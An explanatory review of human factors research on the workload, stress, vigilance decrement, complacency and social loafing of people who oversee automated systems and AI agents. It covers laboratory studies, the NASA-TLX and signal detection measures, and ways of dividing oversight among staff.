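# Workload and stress in overseeing AI systems, and how sharing the work between staff can reduce them

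## What overseeing an automated system demands of a person

Many automated systems have an overseer, a person whose job is to monitor, check, correct or stop them. Overseers work in the control rooms of chemical plants, on flight decks and, increasingly, at office desks, where AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) pause for their approval. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have examined this work since the mid-twentieth century.

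During a night shift in the control room of a chemical plant, automatic controllers hold the temperatures, pressures and flows at their targets, and on almost every night they need no help. The operator watches the displays for eight hours. If a valve sticks at ten past four, the operator has to notice, work out what has gone wrong, and then either call someone more experienced or take manual control, which he or she may not have done in earnest for months.

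### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In the classic account of this problem, *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers who distrust human operators automate everything they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator still has to monitor the system, which people do badly, and handle rare emergencies, which requires practice that automation has taken away.

Bainbridge drew on experiments in which people watch for rare signals, and concluded that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An alarm can replace the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails, and people stop checking a device that has worked well for a long time. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.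 When a computer decides faster than a person can and weighs more variables, the operator cannot check its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Taking over is harder still. A practised operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly in a few moves, but one who has spent months watching tends to overshoot and make the process oscillate. That operator then cannot tell whether an odd reading comes from the original fault or from his or her own last correction. People are also slow to recall knowledge they seldom use. The operator also lacks what researchers now call situation awareness, which means perceiving and understanding the present state of a system and its surroundings. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, and an emergency allows no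 such time. A takeover also calls for more skill than ordinary running because something has usually already gone wrong. Bainbridge's last irony was that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

*Ironies of Automation* is a short argument based on other people's studies, mostly of process plants and cockpits. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply its argument to AI agents, whose overseers often have too much material to review rather than too little. An agent produces plans, reasoning and records of its actions faster than anyone can review them, and it repeatedly requests approval. After many routine requests, people approve without reading properly, a problem known as approval fatigue. The overseer is often also the user, who wants the task finished. Mitchell and colleagues argue that extended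 use of such systems wears down the abilities that oversight requires. Theirs is a position paper, and some of its evidence for lasting decline is preliminary, such as developers' own reports and a study of brain activity in people writing essays with AI. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, similarly warn that in military command, agents that delegate to one another give operators more to supervise and less time to intervene, so an operator's presence does not by itself establish oversight.

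Misplaced trust also makes oversight harder. Automation complacency means checking a system less than its risk of failure warrants, usually because it has been reliable. Automation bias means following an automated recommendation even when other available evidence shows it is wrong.

### Workload, stress, fatigue and burnout

Mental workload is the share of a person's limited attention and working memory that a task takes up. Researchers have never agreed on a definition. *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025), a study of workload measurement in human-computer interaction, cites an earlier review that counted 68. Some definitions are based on the task, some on the person's effort, and some on how well the work turns out.

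Overload means too much to process in the time available, and underload means too little to hold attention. Both can lead to missed errors. Early research, much of it on pilots, concentrated on overload, and many researchers now assume that performance peaks somewhere between the two. But Babaei and colleagues point out that people may adjust to changing demands by trying harder or lowering their goals, so that their results hold up even though they are under strain.

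Hart (2006) noted in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* that a watching task that seems undemanding can carry an extremely high workload because it is boring. Staying alert takes effort even when there is little to do.

Stress is the strain a person feels when demands seem to exceed what they can meet. It depends on what is at stake as well as on how much there is to do, so an overseer with an empty screen may still feel stressed if missing one problem could kill someone. The International Organization for Standardization's *Ergonomic principles related to mental workload* instead uses "mental stress" for the outside influences on a person and "mental strain" for their immediate effect.

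Mental fatigue is short-term exhaustion of attention after sustained effort. *Mental fatigue*, from the European Union Agency for Railways, uses ISO's definition of it as a temporary impairment that depends on how intense the preceding strain was, how long it lasted and how it was spread over time. An older edition of the standard, ISO (1991), distinguished mental fatigue, which requires rest rather than a change of activity, from monotony and reduced vigilance, which disappear quickly once the task or surroundings change. People can feel tired in either condition, so an overseer bored by forty quiet minutes and one worn out by six busy hours may both say they are tired, but moving to another desk would help only the bored one.

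Burnout lasts much longer than fatigue. *Burn-out an "occupational phenomenon"* (World Health Organization, 2019) attributes it to chronic workplace stress that has not been successfully managed, and does not class it as a medical condition. Its signs are exhaustion, detachment from the job and reduced effectiveness. Fatigue and burnout need not occur together. An overseer can be exhausted after one very bad night and recover with two days off, while a colleague who never has an overloaded hour can burn out after years of smaller pressures.

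### Demands without control

Equally heavy work strains some people more than others, and one influential explanation is that they differ in how much control they have over it. *Job Demands, Job Decision Latitude, and Mental Strain* (Karasek, 1979) distinguishes a job's demands from the worker's decision latitude. Demands are pressures such as working fast, having too little time, and facing conflicting requests. Decision latitude, or control, is the worker's freedom to use skill and to decide how to meet those demands. Karasek expected mental strain to be greatest where demands are high and latitude is low. Jobs high in both are "active", and people learn in them, while jobs low in both are "passive", and people in them gradually stop solving problems.

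Karasek tested the idea on surveys of working men in the United States and Sweden. In the United States, an estimated 43 percent of the tenth of workers with the highest job strain had marked symptoms of depression, compared with 17 percent of the tenth with the lowest. In Sweden, the shares were 30 and 11 percent. For exhaustion, they were 34 and 11 percent in the United States and 49 and 20 percent in Sweden. The same Swedish men answered the survey in 1968 and 1974, and those whose jobs had become more demanding and less free tended to develop more symptoms. This counts against the possibility that strained people had simply ended up in bad jobs.

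It is less certain that control protects people from heavy demands in particular, rather than helping them whatever the demands are. Karasek found only moderate evidence that high demands and low control together do more harm than the sum of their separate effects. *Ten years on* (Häusser, Mojzisch and colleagues, 2010) reviewed 83 later studies and reached a similar conclusion. Demands and control each mattered in almost every sample that was large enough, though support was weaker in studies that followed people over time. Evidence for a protective effect was very weak overall, and seemed to depend on whether the control was of the same kind as the demand. One experiment gives the protective effect some support. Häusser, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2011), in *Endocrinological and psychological responses to job stressors*, had 77 young adults work at a simulated computer workplace for over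 two hours and concluded that job control may reduce the effect of high demands on cortisol, a stress hormone.

An overseer who answers for every decision of a fast system, but cannot slow it down or refuse the next request, has a high-strain job in Karasek's sense. Someone who watches a quiet system and may do nothing except telephone a supervisor has a job closer to his passive type. Karasek found no marked rise in strain symptoms in passive jobs, although dissatisfaction was higher. Pressure and authority were only weakly related in the American survey, with a correlation of 0.11. Bainbridge cited a preliminary study that fits Karasek's pattern, in which control-room operators had lower stress and better health when their processes were easier to control. If control has to match the demand, as the 2010 review suggests, letting overseers choose their own shifts would do little about a pace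 they cannot change, and permission to pause the queue might help more.

### Measuring the strain

The most common measure of workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that people fill in during a task or just after it. In *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, Hart and Staveland collected ratings of ten workload-related factors in 16 experiments, from simple laboratory tasks to aircraft simulations, and chose six scales. Each scale runs from 0 to 100 in steps of five. The two right-hand columns below show invented ratings for two shifts.

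| Scale | What the person rates | Quiet watch | Busy queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking and perceiving the task took | 60 | 70 |
| Physical demand | How much bodily activity it took | 10 | 10 |
| Temporal demand | How much time pressure they felt | 10 | 80 |
| Performance | How well they did (0 is good, 100 is poor) | 40 | 30 |
| Effort | How hard they worked to do that well | 80 | 60 |
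| Frustration | How irritated, stressed or discouraged they felt | 70 | 20 |
| Plain average | | 45 | 45 |

In the original procedure, the person also compares all 15 pairs of scales and picks the more relevant scale in each. The number of times a scale is picked, from 0 to 5, is its weight. The overall score is the sum of each rating times its weight, divided by 15. Many researchers now skip this step and take the plain average, called the "raw" TLX. Hart found 29 comparisons of the two versions, with mixed results on which was more sensitive.

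The two invented shifts both average 45, but the first overseer needs relief from tedium and the second needs fewer requests, so the individual ratings are more useful here than the overall score. Ratings also depend on what the person did just before, and Hart saw no defensible "redline" above which workload is too high. Babaei and colleagues cite evidence that ratings follow an S-shaped curve, so a score of 80 does not mean a third more workload than 60. In two samples, people who only had to wait still scored 12 and 14.8.

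Stress questionnaires cover a longer period. In those Karasek used, workers answered questions about tiredness in the morning, complete exhaustion in the evening, worry, nervousness and poor sleep. People may understate symptoms they find embarrassing, and strained people may describe their jobs as worse than they are. Karasek could check some of the job descriptions against Swedish officials' ratings of the skill that occupations required. These ratings correlated with the workers' own accounts at between 0.64 and 0.69. Accounts of job demands were checked far less in this way.

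Researchers can measure workload and stress without self-report by recording variation in the time between heartbeats (heart rate variability), electrical activity in the brain (EEG) or cortisol levels. These measures often disagree with the questionnaires and with one another. *What do subjective workload scales really measure?* (Matthews, De Winter and Hancock, 2019) describes a study in which workload ratings and readings from five physiological sensors were largely independent. Researchers usually take low heart rate variability as a sign of high workload, but in some simulations harder tasks raised the variability.

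Workload ratings are a poor guide to performance. Matthews and colleagues set out ten results from attention-demanding tasks, and people who reported a higher workload clearly performed worse in only four of them. Among 342 people who did a 12-minute watching task, reported workload and performance were almost uncorrelated (−0.01). A new staffing arrangement could therefore lower overseers' workload scores while their error detection stays the same or gets worse, so a fair test has to measure both.

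### Ways to divide the work

Engineers can ease an overseer's job with better alarms and displays. Employers can also change who watches, for how long and alongside whom. Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotation, shifts, separate roles and a second reviewer for consequential actions, though they propose these measures and did not test them. An employer can divide oversight along six lines, and can combine them:

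- By time: in rotation, people move between watching and other work after a set period, which could relieve monotony and flagging vigilance, though fatigue would still need rest.
- By object: separate caseloads give each overseer their own systems or cases, which could limit how much any one person has to keep in mind.
- By availability: in a shared queue, any free overseer takes the next request from any system, which could spare one person a pile-up while a colleague sits idle.
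- By duplication: two or more people check the same thing (human redundancy), which could relieve each of being the only safeguard, unless they put in less effort because the task is shared (social loafing).
- By role: one person watches while another handles a different part of the job, such as talking to customers or repairing faults, which could relieve both of competing tasks.
- By difficulty: escalation passes hard or serious cases to more specialised staff, which could relieve first-line overseers of decisions beyond their training. Bainbridge saw the catch in 1983: the expert who takes the call will be out of practice as well, unless he or she has kept up the skill.

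## Laboratory experiments on watching automation for long periods

Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective watching originated in a wartime problem. British aircrews on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for the blips that marked German submarines. They were well trained and motivated, but the longer they watched, the more blips they missed. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. His experiments, published in 1948, began the laboratory study of vigilance, the ability to keep watch for rare signals over a long period.

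### Mackworth's clock test

Mackworth replaced the radar screen with a simpler display, which Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A six-inch pointer moved around a plain white face, one equal step each second. It skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every hundred movements, and participants had to report each skip. Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hour sessions with a half-hour rest between them.

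*Vigilance and Target Detection* (Warm, 1993) reports that accuracy fell by about 10 percent after the first 30 minutes of a two-hour watch, then declined more slowly. Researchers call this the vigilance decrement, a fall in detection or a slowing of responses as a watch goes on. People who rested after the first half-hour recovered completely.

Mackworth also tried adding a second duty. One group watched the clock for two hours while waiting for telephone instructions. They did worse overall, but improved sharply after the only message, which came an hour in and encouraged them to try harder. Another group had a second display, on which an aircraft supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth told them to expect more signals then, but this made no difference. The telephone call may have helped because it encouraged people or simply because it broke the monotony. *The vigilance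 decrement* (2025), a historical review, groups the call with the rest break as an interruption.

Later experiments showed that most of the decline in watchers' performance comes early. Warm's chapter cites a review of many watching tasks in which the decline was complete after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. On very demanding tasks it can start within the first few minutes. Relieving watchers every 30 minutes therefore prevents hours of reduced performance, but much of the decline has already happened by the time relief arrives. This supports shorter turns, such as the 20-minute limits on baggage screening, or very short pauses. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, people watched a Mackworth-style clock while also pressing a button whenever a light flashed. A 30-second pause every five minutes greatly reduced both the fall in detection and the slowing of responses.

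However, no time limit will suit everybody. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, note that the familiar curve of declining performance, steep at first and then flatter, is a group average that individuals seldom follow closely. A flat curve can also hide poor performance. In experiments by Adams and his associates, people watched between 6 and 36 sources at once for several hours, and their performance declined little or not at all, but they missed signals throughout.

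### The strain of watching

In *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*, Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) drew on workload ratings, measurements of blood flow in the brain, and studies of how people felt before and after a watch to argue that this kind of watching is demanding and stressful. Psychologists had long regarded it as tedious but easy, and thought that detection fell because people with too little to do became less alert.

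People rate the workload of watching tasks towards the upper end of the NASA-TLX scale, generally above that of memory search, mental arithmetic and grammatical reasoning. Mental demand and frustration contribute most to the score. Ratings are higher when signals are harder to see and when the events people must inspect come faster. This suggests that people aren't only complaining about boredom, since the difficulty of the signals should hardly affect that.

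An earlier experiment by the same research group measured workload, stress and detection together. In *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*, Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003) had 64 students act as inspectors in an electronics factory for 50 minutes. Every three seconds, the students saw a picture of a part for a fifth of a second. Each picture showed a large dot between two small ones, and the part was damaged if one of the small dots was too far out. One part in 20 was damaged, or 50 in total. The students had handed in their watches and phones and did not know how long the task would last.

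Half of the students pressed a key for each damaged part. The other half pressed it for each good part and did not press it for damaged ones. Other researchers had devised this second procedure to make responding automatic and therefore mindless. If people miss signals because they have stopped making an effort, the second group should have reported less workload and stress.

Detection fell in both groups. It fell less steeply among those who pressed for good parts, but they also wrongly rejected far more good parts (15.8 percent against 3.0 percent). Average workload was almost identical in the two groups and near the upper end of the scale. Both groups finished with more distress (feeling tenser, unhappier and less in control) than a large British comparison sample, and with less energy, motivation and concentration. Their worries about how well they were doing rose from 0.20 standard deviations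 below the comparison average to 0.56 above it.

Grier and colleagues also asked other students to sort playing cards, to check that the questionnaires could register an easy task. The card sorters reported much lower workload and less distress, but they worked for only four minutes, which may explain some of the difference. The two watching groups are a fairer comparison because both worked for 50 minutes, but each questionnaire went to only 16 people in each group. High ratings also do not rule out wandering attention, because someone who keeps drifting off and forcing their mind back to the screen could well find the task exhausting.

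Strain also appears in measures other than workload questionnaires. In a three-hour experiment by Frankenhaeuser and colleagues, adrenaline and noradrenaline rose both in people who watched for changes in a light and in people who worked a busy set of buttons, levers and pedals. Over three hours of simulated sentry duty, soldiers went from feeling vigorous to feeling tired and became slower to spot targets. The researchers recommended limiting such duty to an hour or less.

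Alternating between watching and other work does not necessarily prevent fatigue and strain. Warm and his coworkers had people work three 12-hour days in a row, with four one-hour watches each day and data entry in between. The participants became more drowsy, strained and tired over each day and over the week. The effect was greatest when the data entry was heavy and when the watching task required comparing each item with a remembered standard. Overseers who switch from watching a screen to a lot of urgent paperwork may therefore feel little more rested.

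Detection can also improve without any drop in strain. In another of Warm's experiments, brief whiffs of peppermint helped people detect more signals than plain air did, but people still rated the task as just as demanding and felt just as stressed.

### Why detection falls

Researchers still disagree about what causes the decrement. According to the resource account, each judgement draws on a limited mental capacity, and continuous watching uses it up faster than it recovers. Helton and Russell (2015) stress that the account refers to particular processes that control attention, not to willpower in general. If this account is right, harder tasks should produce larger decrements, and several experiments have found this. Lack of sleep, which should leave people with less capacity at the start, also makes the decrement worse.

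Measurements of blood flow offer some further support. *Cerebral Hemodynamics and Vigilance Performance* (Warm, Matthews and Parasuraman, 2009) describes an experiment in which people compared the lengths of lines for 30 minutes while an ultrasound device measured how fast blood moved through the arteries supplying each side of the brain. Blood flow fell along with detection. It stayed steady in people who looked at the same display with no task to do, so the fall depended on doing the task. But the brain may also need less blood when people make less effort, so the result doesn't show whether their capacity ran out or their effort dropped.

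According to the underload account, monotonous tasks bore people and give them little reason to stay engaged, so they begin to respond automatically or think about something else. People report more stray thoughts as a task goes on. They sometimes do worse on an undemanding task than when they have two tasks at once, and making a task more varied or engaging can improve detection. These findings would be surprising if the only problem were that watching exhausts people.

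Some newer theories combine the two. In the resource-control account, capacity stays constant and the mind wanders by default, but people become less able to keep it on the task over time. Hemmerich and colleagues consider the evidence for this promising but limited. Low and high mental load may also both be harmful. One recent experiment found a marked decrement at both levels but none at an intermediate level, though a later study did not reproduce the pattern.

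The disagreement over whether overseers are bored or exhausted matters for rotation, because moving to a different screen would help a bored overseer but not an exhausted one. Mackworth's half-hour break does not show which explanation is right, because a rest both relieves boredom and gives people time to recover.

A fall in detection can also mean different things about what the watcher is doing. Since the early 1960s, many researchers have analysed it with signal detection theory, which uses two rates: hits, the share of real signals that a person reports, and false alarms, the share of harmless events that the person wrongly reports. From these they calculate sensitivity, or how well the person can tell signals from other events, and the criterion, or how much evidence the person needs before reporting one:

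- sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)
- criterion: *c* = −½ [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

*z* converts a proportion into the matching position on a standard bell curve. A higher *c* means the watcher is more cautious about reporting a fault. In the invented example below, an overseer catches 85 percent of faults at first and 70 percent later, for three different reasons.

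| | Hits | False alarms | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 85% | 5% | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Later: more cautious | 70% | 1.5% | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| Later: less able to tell faults apart | 70% | 13% | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| Later: not looking 18% of the time | 70% | 4% | 2.3 | 0.6 |

A supervisor who counted only the faults caught would see the same decline in all three cases. The cautious overseer may need feedback, or reassurance that false alarms carry no penalty. The one who can no longer tell faults from normal operation may need rest or a clearer display, and the one who is not looking needs a break or fewer distractions. The last row also shows a problem described in the 2025 historical review. When someone stops paying attention for a while, the calculation makes them appear to have become both less sensitive and more cautious.

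Since the 1960s, experiments have disagreed about whether people on long watches become less able to distinguish signals (lower sensitivity) or more cautious about reporting them. In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory found that watchers became more cautious but no less sensitive, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity fell. More recent studies, reviewed by Hemmerich and colleagues, consider lapses of attention separately. One study linked the decline in performance to greater caution, lower sensitivity and more lapses, but later studies using the same approach found reliable effects only for caution and lapses. These results suggest that an overseer late in a watch can often still recognise a fault, but is less willing to report it or is sometimes not paying attention when it appears.

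The psychologist Peter Hancock makes a more basic objection. He argues that the decrement arises largely because laboratory experimenters make people watch something they have no reason to care about. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that people supervising automated cars also get worse at detecting critical events over time, and that similar declines occur in military surveillance. But they also cite a study of mammogram inspection, a high-stakes task, in which sensitivity did not fall. The decrement is common enough that an employer should expect it, but its size and timing in one job are a poor guide to another.

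### Complacency and competing duties

In Mackworth's test, people looked for the signals themselves. When people oversee an automated system, the machine usually looks for the signals and they have to notice when it fails, often alongside other work.

In a flight simulation study by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), participants kept a moving target centred and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and dealt with faults. The system sometimes missed a fault, which the participant then had to notice and correct. The system's reliability stayed the same throughout the session for some participants and alternated between higher and lower for others.

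After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people whose system had variable reliability. The researchers took this as the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. But when monitoring the gauges was the only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, and the type of reliability made no difference.

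Complacency seems to have required other duties as well as too much trust in the machine, since it did not appear in the single-task condition, where participants could also have learned to trust it. A person with three things to watch must keep choosing where to look. The target drifts if nobody steers, and the fuel runs down, but the gauges usually need no attention, so the person neglects them. A system that gets noticeably worse now and then gives the person a reason to check it again, whereas steady performance does not, even if the system misses faults at a regular rate.

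Some of this neglect may be a sensible use of limited attention. Someone who checks a reliable system less in order to do other work well will still miss a failure occasionally. Missed failures alone therefore cannot prove complacency, and researchers also need to measure how often people check. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey did this in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, using a simulated control room with several tasks and an automated system that never failed. Over 48 minutes, people working alone checked the system slightly more often as time went on, while people who believed that a partner was also checking it checked less. Reliable automation and competing tasks therefore do not always lead a lone overseer to stop checking, at least within an hour.

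Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments that followed and reached a similar explanation, that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. It affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. Automation bias also affected both groups, and training and instructions to check did not reliably prevent it.

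Practice does help with some other monitoring problems. In an experiment by Fisk and Schneider (1981), people who had practised over several hundred trials until they recognised a signal automatically showed no vigilance decrement. This kind of practice makes a signal easier to recognise once a person is looking at it, but it does not make someone with two other tasks look at the right gauge.

The 1993 experiment is a good argument for having one person monitor the automation while a colleague handles the competing duties. But the monitoring job would then be much like watching Mackworth's clock, with the same boredom and strain. The efficient detection in the single-task condition does not show that such a job is safe, because the difficulty and frequency of signals strongly affect how well people watch, and a failure on an engine gauge may be easier to spot than a pointer skipping one step.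 Having staff swap roles after short turns might avoid both the distraction of competing duties and the strain of long watches, provided that the other work is light enough to let the watcher recover.

### Watching the output of AI

People overseeing an AI system often have to read and judge its output, which takes longer than noticing a skipped step. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) discusses this problem in computer security, where AI tools investigate suspicious events and write out their reasoning for a person to review, but write it faster than anyone can read.

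Their example is a submarine technician who operates the combat systems and, in their proposal, also monitors security alerts for a network of nearly a thousand nodes. A serious intrusion appears in the same list as a notice about outdated printer software, and some of the alerts can never be cleared. The technician stops trusting the alerts because so many are harmless, whereas the 1993 participants missed failures because they seldom had reason to check the system. In both cases the person also has more urgent things to do.

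Conklin and colleagues propose adjusting the amount of review to how busy the crew is. Software would estimate this from data the submarine already records, such as its depth, the number of nearby vessels and how often it has changed course, so nobody would have to wear sensors. When the crew was busy, the AI would handle more low-value alerts by itself. For other alerts, the technician would check one risky step or the whole explanation, or the AI would send the case to specialists on shore if the submarine could contact them. When outside connections made an attack more likely, the system would show the technician more alerts, however busy the crew was.

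The proposal could relieve an overloaded technician, but Conklin and colleagues recognise that it could also encourage complacency, since the AI would take over more of the work just when the technician was busy with other duties. They would keep a record of every alert the AI handled alone and regularly make the technician review a sample. They hope these reviews would have an effect like that of variable reliability in the earlier experiments. That seems likely only if the sample contains some mistakes, because reviewing only correct decisions would give the technician more reason to trust the system.

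No experiment with operators has tested this design. Conklin and colleagues' central hypothesis is that a submarine's surroundings can predict how well its crew reviews alerts. To test it, researchers would have to vary the other demands on operators and measure how many real problems they catch and miss, and how long each decision takes. Workload ratings would also show whether operators felt less strained under the new arrangement.

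Experiments on watching automation are harder to run with AI agents than with a clock. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent that builds up a memory may behave differently from one week to the next, even if nobody has deliberately changed it. They also note that researchers can judge whether people rely on a system too much only if they know how well it performs. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh could set the reliability of their automation in advance. Researchers studying people who supervise an agent may have to replay recorded output containing known errors, which keeps the test fair but leaves out how the agent responds to correction.

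## Two people checking the same automated system

When a lone overseer is likely to miss failures because of tiredness, trust in the system or competing duties, organisations usually add a second. Airliners carry two pilots, many hospitals have two radiologists read each mammogram, car developers have put two operators in a test vehicle, and some laws require two people to confirm a decision. The reasoning comes from engineering, where a spare pump or sensor takes over when the main one fails.

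### The arithmetic of a second checker

Suppose an overseer misses one failure in 10. If a second overseer of equal skill checks the same system, and the two miss failures independently, both will miss only one failure in 100 (1/10 × 1/10). A third such overseer would reduce this to one in 1,000. Independence here means that the second person is equally likely to miss a failure whether or not the first person missed it. Two people seldom come close to this, although two well-separated sensors can.

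People looking at the same screen tend to miss the same things, because a faint or misleading reading is hard for both of them. Let *p* be the share of failures that each person misses, and *ρ* the correlation between their misses (0 if these are unrelated, 1 if the two always miss the same failures). Then:

*P*(both miss) = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

If each person misses 10 percent of the system's errors, a correlation of 0.3 between their misses raises the pair's miss rate from 1 percent to 3.7 percent. That is still far lower than one person's 10 percent, but nearly four times the rate expected if their misses were independent.

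Sharing a task with a colleague can also reduce how hard each person tries. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) cites classic experiments in which people clapped more quietly, or pulled less hard on a rope, in a group than alone. This effect, called social loafing, is most likely when nobody can tell who contributed what, when a partner is doing well, and when both people are doing the same thing. One explanation is that people work hard on a joint task only as far as they expect their own effort to affect the result, which a checker with a good partner has little reason to expect.

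Loafing raises *p*, the chance of missing a failure, for both people, but a pair who loaf a little can still miss fewer failures than one diligent person. If their misses stayed independent and each missed 20 failures in 100 instead of 10, together they would miss 4 in 100. Each would have to miss about 32 in 100 before the pair did no better than one diligent person, who misses 10.

Losses in individual reliability can add up in larger groups. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts called for more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan replied in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards might make the sites less secure, because a single cause can defeat several safeguards at once, people shirk when others share the duty, and people who feel safer may take more risks. Cymek and colleagues cite his calculation for a crew in which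 each added person lowers everyone's reliability by about 15 percent. Two or three people are then more reliable than one, but a larger crew eventually becomes less reliable. The table illustrates this for people who would each catch 90 percent of failures alone and lose 15 percentage points for every added colleague.

| People checking | Each catches | Crew catches | Crew would catch without loafing |
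|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 75% | 93.8% | 99% |
| 3 | 60% | 93.6% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 45% | 90.8% | 99.99% |
| 5 | 30% | 83.2% | 99.999% |

The decline depends on the losses continuing at that rate. If each new colleague instead removed 15 percent of whatever reliability was left, the crew would need eleven members before it did worse than one person. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three reasons. Experiments are still needed to measure how much people really loaf, because a simulation can only show what follows from its assumptions about people.

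### A control room with and without a partner

The 2016 control-room experiment by Cymek and colleagues measured the loss directly. The 36 participants, all but one of them students, did three jobs at once. They calculated how much of each chemical to order, opened and closed valves in sequence to change a coolant, and watched an automated system that diagnosed one reaction chamber after another and announced what it would do. For example, it might report that the temperature was high and would be lowered. To check a diagnosis fully, a participant had to click on two readings and compare them with it. Anyone who did nothing for five seconds lost the chance to check. There were 144 of these trials.

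Participants in one group worked alone. The researchers introduced each participant in the other group to a partner and seated the two side by side with a partition between them. They told the partners that both would monitor the automation, that each would do the other two jobs alone, and that only the team's result would count. The partners did not actually work as a team, but the researchers later combined their records and counted a trial as covered if at least one partner had fully checked it.

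| | Trials fully checked, out of 144 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A person working alone | 112.28 | 78% |
| A person who believed a partner was also checking | 84.56 | 59% |
| Both partners combined | 125.00 | 87% |
| Two independent people at the solo rate (calculated) | 137 | 95% |

A second person should have added about 25 trials to the number checked, but added only about 13. The difference between pairs and lone workers was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.18), though an experiment this small could easily miss a modest benefit. Two partners together made about 169 full checks, 50 percent more than a lone worker, but covered only 11 percent more trials.

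The pairs fell short because each partner checked less, not because partners wasted effort checking the same trials. Two people who each checked 59 percent of trials at random would together cover about 119 of them, slightly fewer than the real pairs did.

Pairs did better than lone workers for about the first eight minutes, but the advantage nearly vanished as lone workers began to check more. Participants with a partner felt less solely responsible for the automation but reported being just as motivated as those working alone. Asking overseers whether they are still trying hard may therefore not reveal loafing.

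Because the automation never failed, the experiment could not show whether fewer checks led to more missed failures. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) reports two further experiments that tested this. People who shared the monitoring and expected only a team evaluation checked less and found 25 percent fewer failures than people working alone. Their combined results were no better than one person's. People who shared the monitoring but expected individual feedback after the experiment checked and detected failures about as well as people working alone, and their teams did better than a single person.

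Loafing on this scale matters most on tasks that people already do well alone. If two people each find 25 percent fewer failures than they would alone, and their misses are independent, the pair finds more failures than a lone worker only if that worker would find fewer than eight in nine. A second checker therefore helps more on tasks that people do badly alone.

### Two-person crews

A crew that shares one set of controls might do better than two strangers separated by a partition, since one member can point out what the other has missed. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested such crews in a flight simulation study published in 2000, and Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. The 144 students formed 48 pairs and 48 one-person crews. The pilot followed a moving target with a joystick and pressed buttons when the aircraft passed points on a map or when gauges entered a red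 zone. An automated aid announced these events, but it missed six of them and gave six wrong instructions. The researchers told all the students that the aid could be wrong but the map and gauges were always correct.

In pairs, a co-pilot helped monitor the map and gauges and also did multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's navigation and radio duties. On average, crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Having a second member made no significant difference to either kind of error. If both members had monitored independently, each as well as a lone pilot, a pair should have missed only about 0.6 of the six events.

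The study did not record how often each person checked the gauges, so loafing is only one possible explanation. The co-pilot may have been busy with arithmetic, or may have spotted an error too late to stop the pilot, the only one who could press the buttons. A companion study with professional pilots also found errors of both kinds in two-person crews, but did not test pilots working alone for comparison.

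Training had a small effect. Participants whose training explained both kinds of error followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. Ordering participants to verify every instruction did not reliably help, and neither did showing the word "Verify" on the screen. Nothing the researchers tried reduced the number of missed events. An employer who wants staff to follow fewer wrong instructions would apparently do better to explain automation bias to one overseer than to add an untrained colleague.

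### One check after another

Two people can also check in sequence, as when one nurse calculates a dose and another calculates it again. The employer has to decide whether the second person sees the first one's answer or works without it, which is called a blinded check.

Cymek and Manzey compared the two methods in 2022, in experiments that Cymek describes in the later paper. Participants inspected the quality of chemicals while doing two other jobs. When the check was blinded, neither inspector loafed. When the second inspectors could see the decisions of a highly reliable first inspector, they checked much less and missed more defects than people working alone. They did not put the effort they saved into their other jobs. Even so, pairs found more defects than single inspectors under both methods.

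A partner's mistakes seem to discourage loafing. In a proofreading experiment, people who checked after a highly reliable colleague spent less time and missed more errors, but those who checked after a less reliable one did not. In another study, the researchers told some second inspectors that their colleague was very experienced. These inspectors did no worse than others, probably because they could see that the colleague had found only 66 percent of the flaws. Similarly, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found that people monitor automation more closely when its reliability varies.

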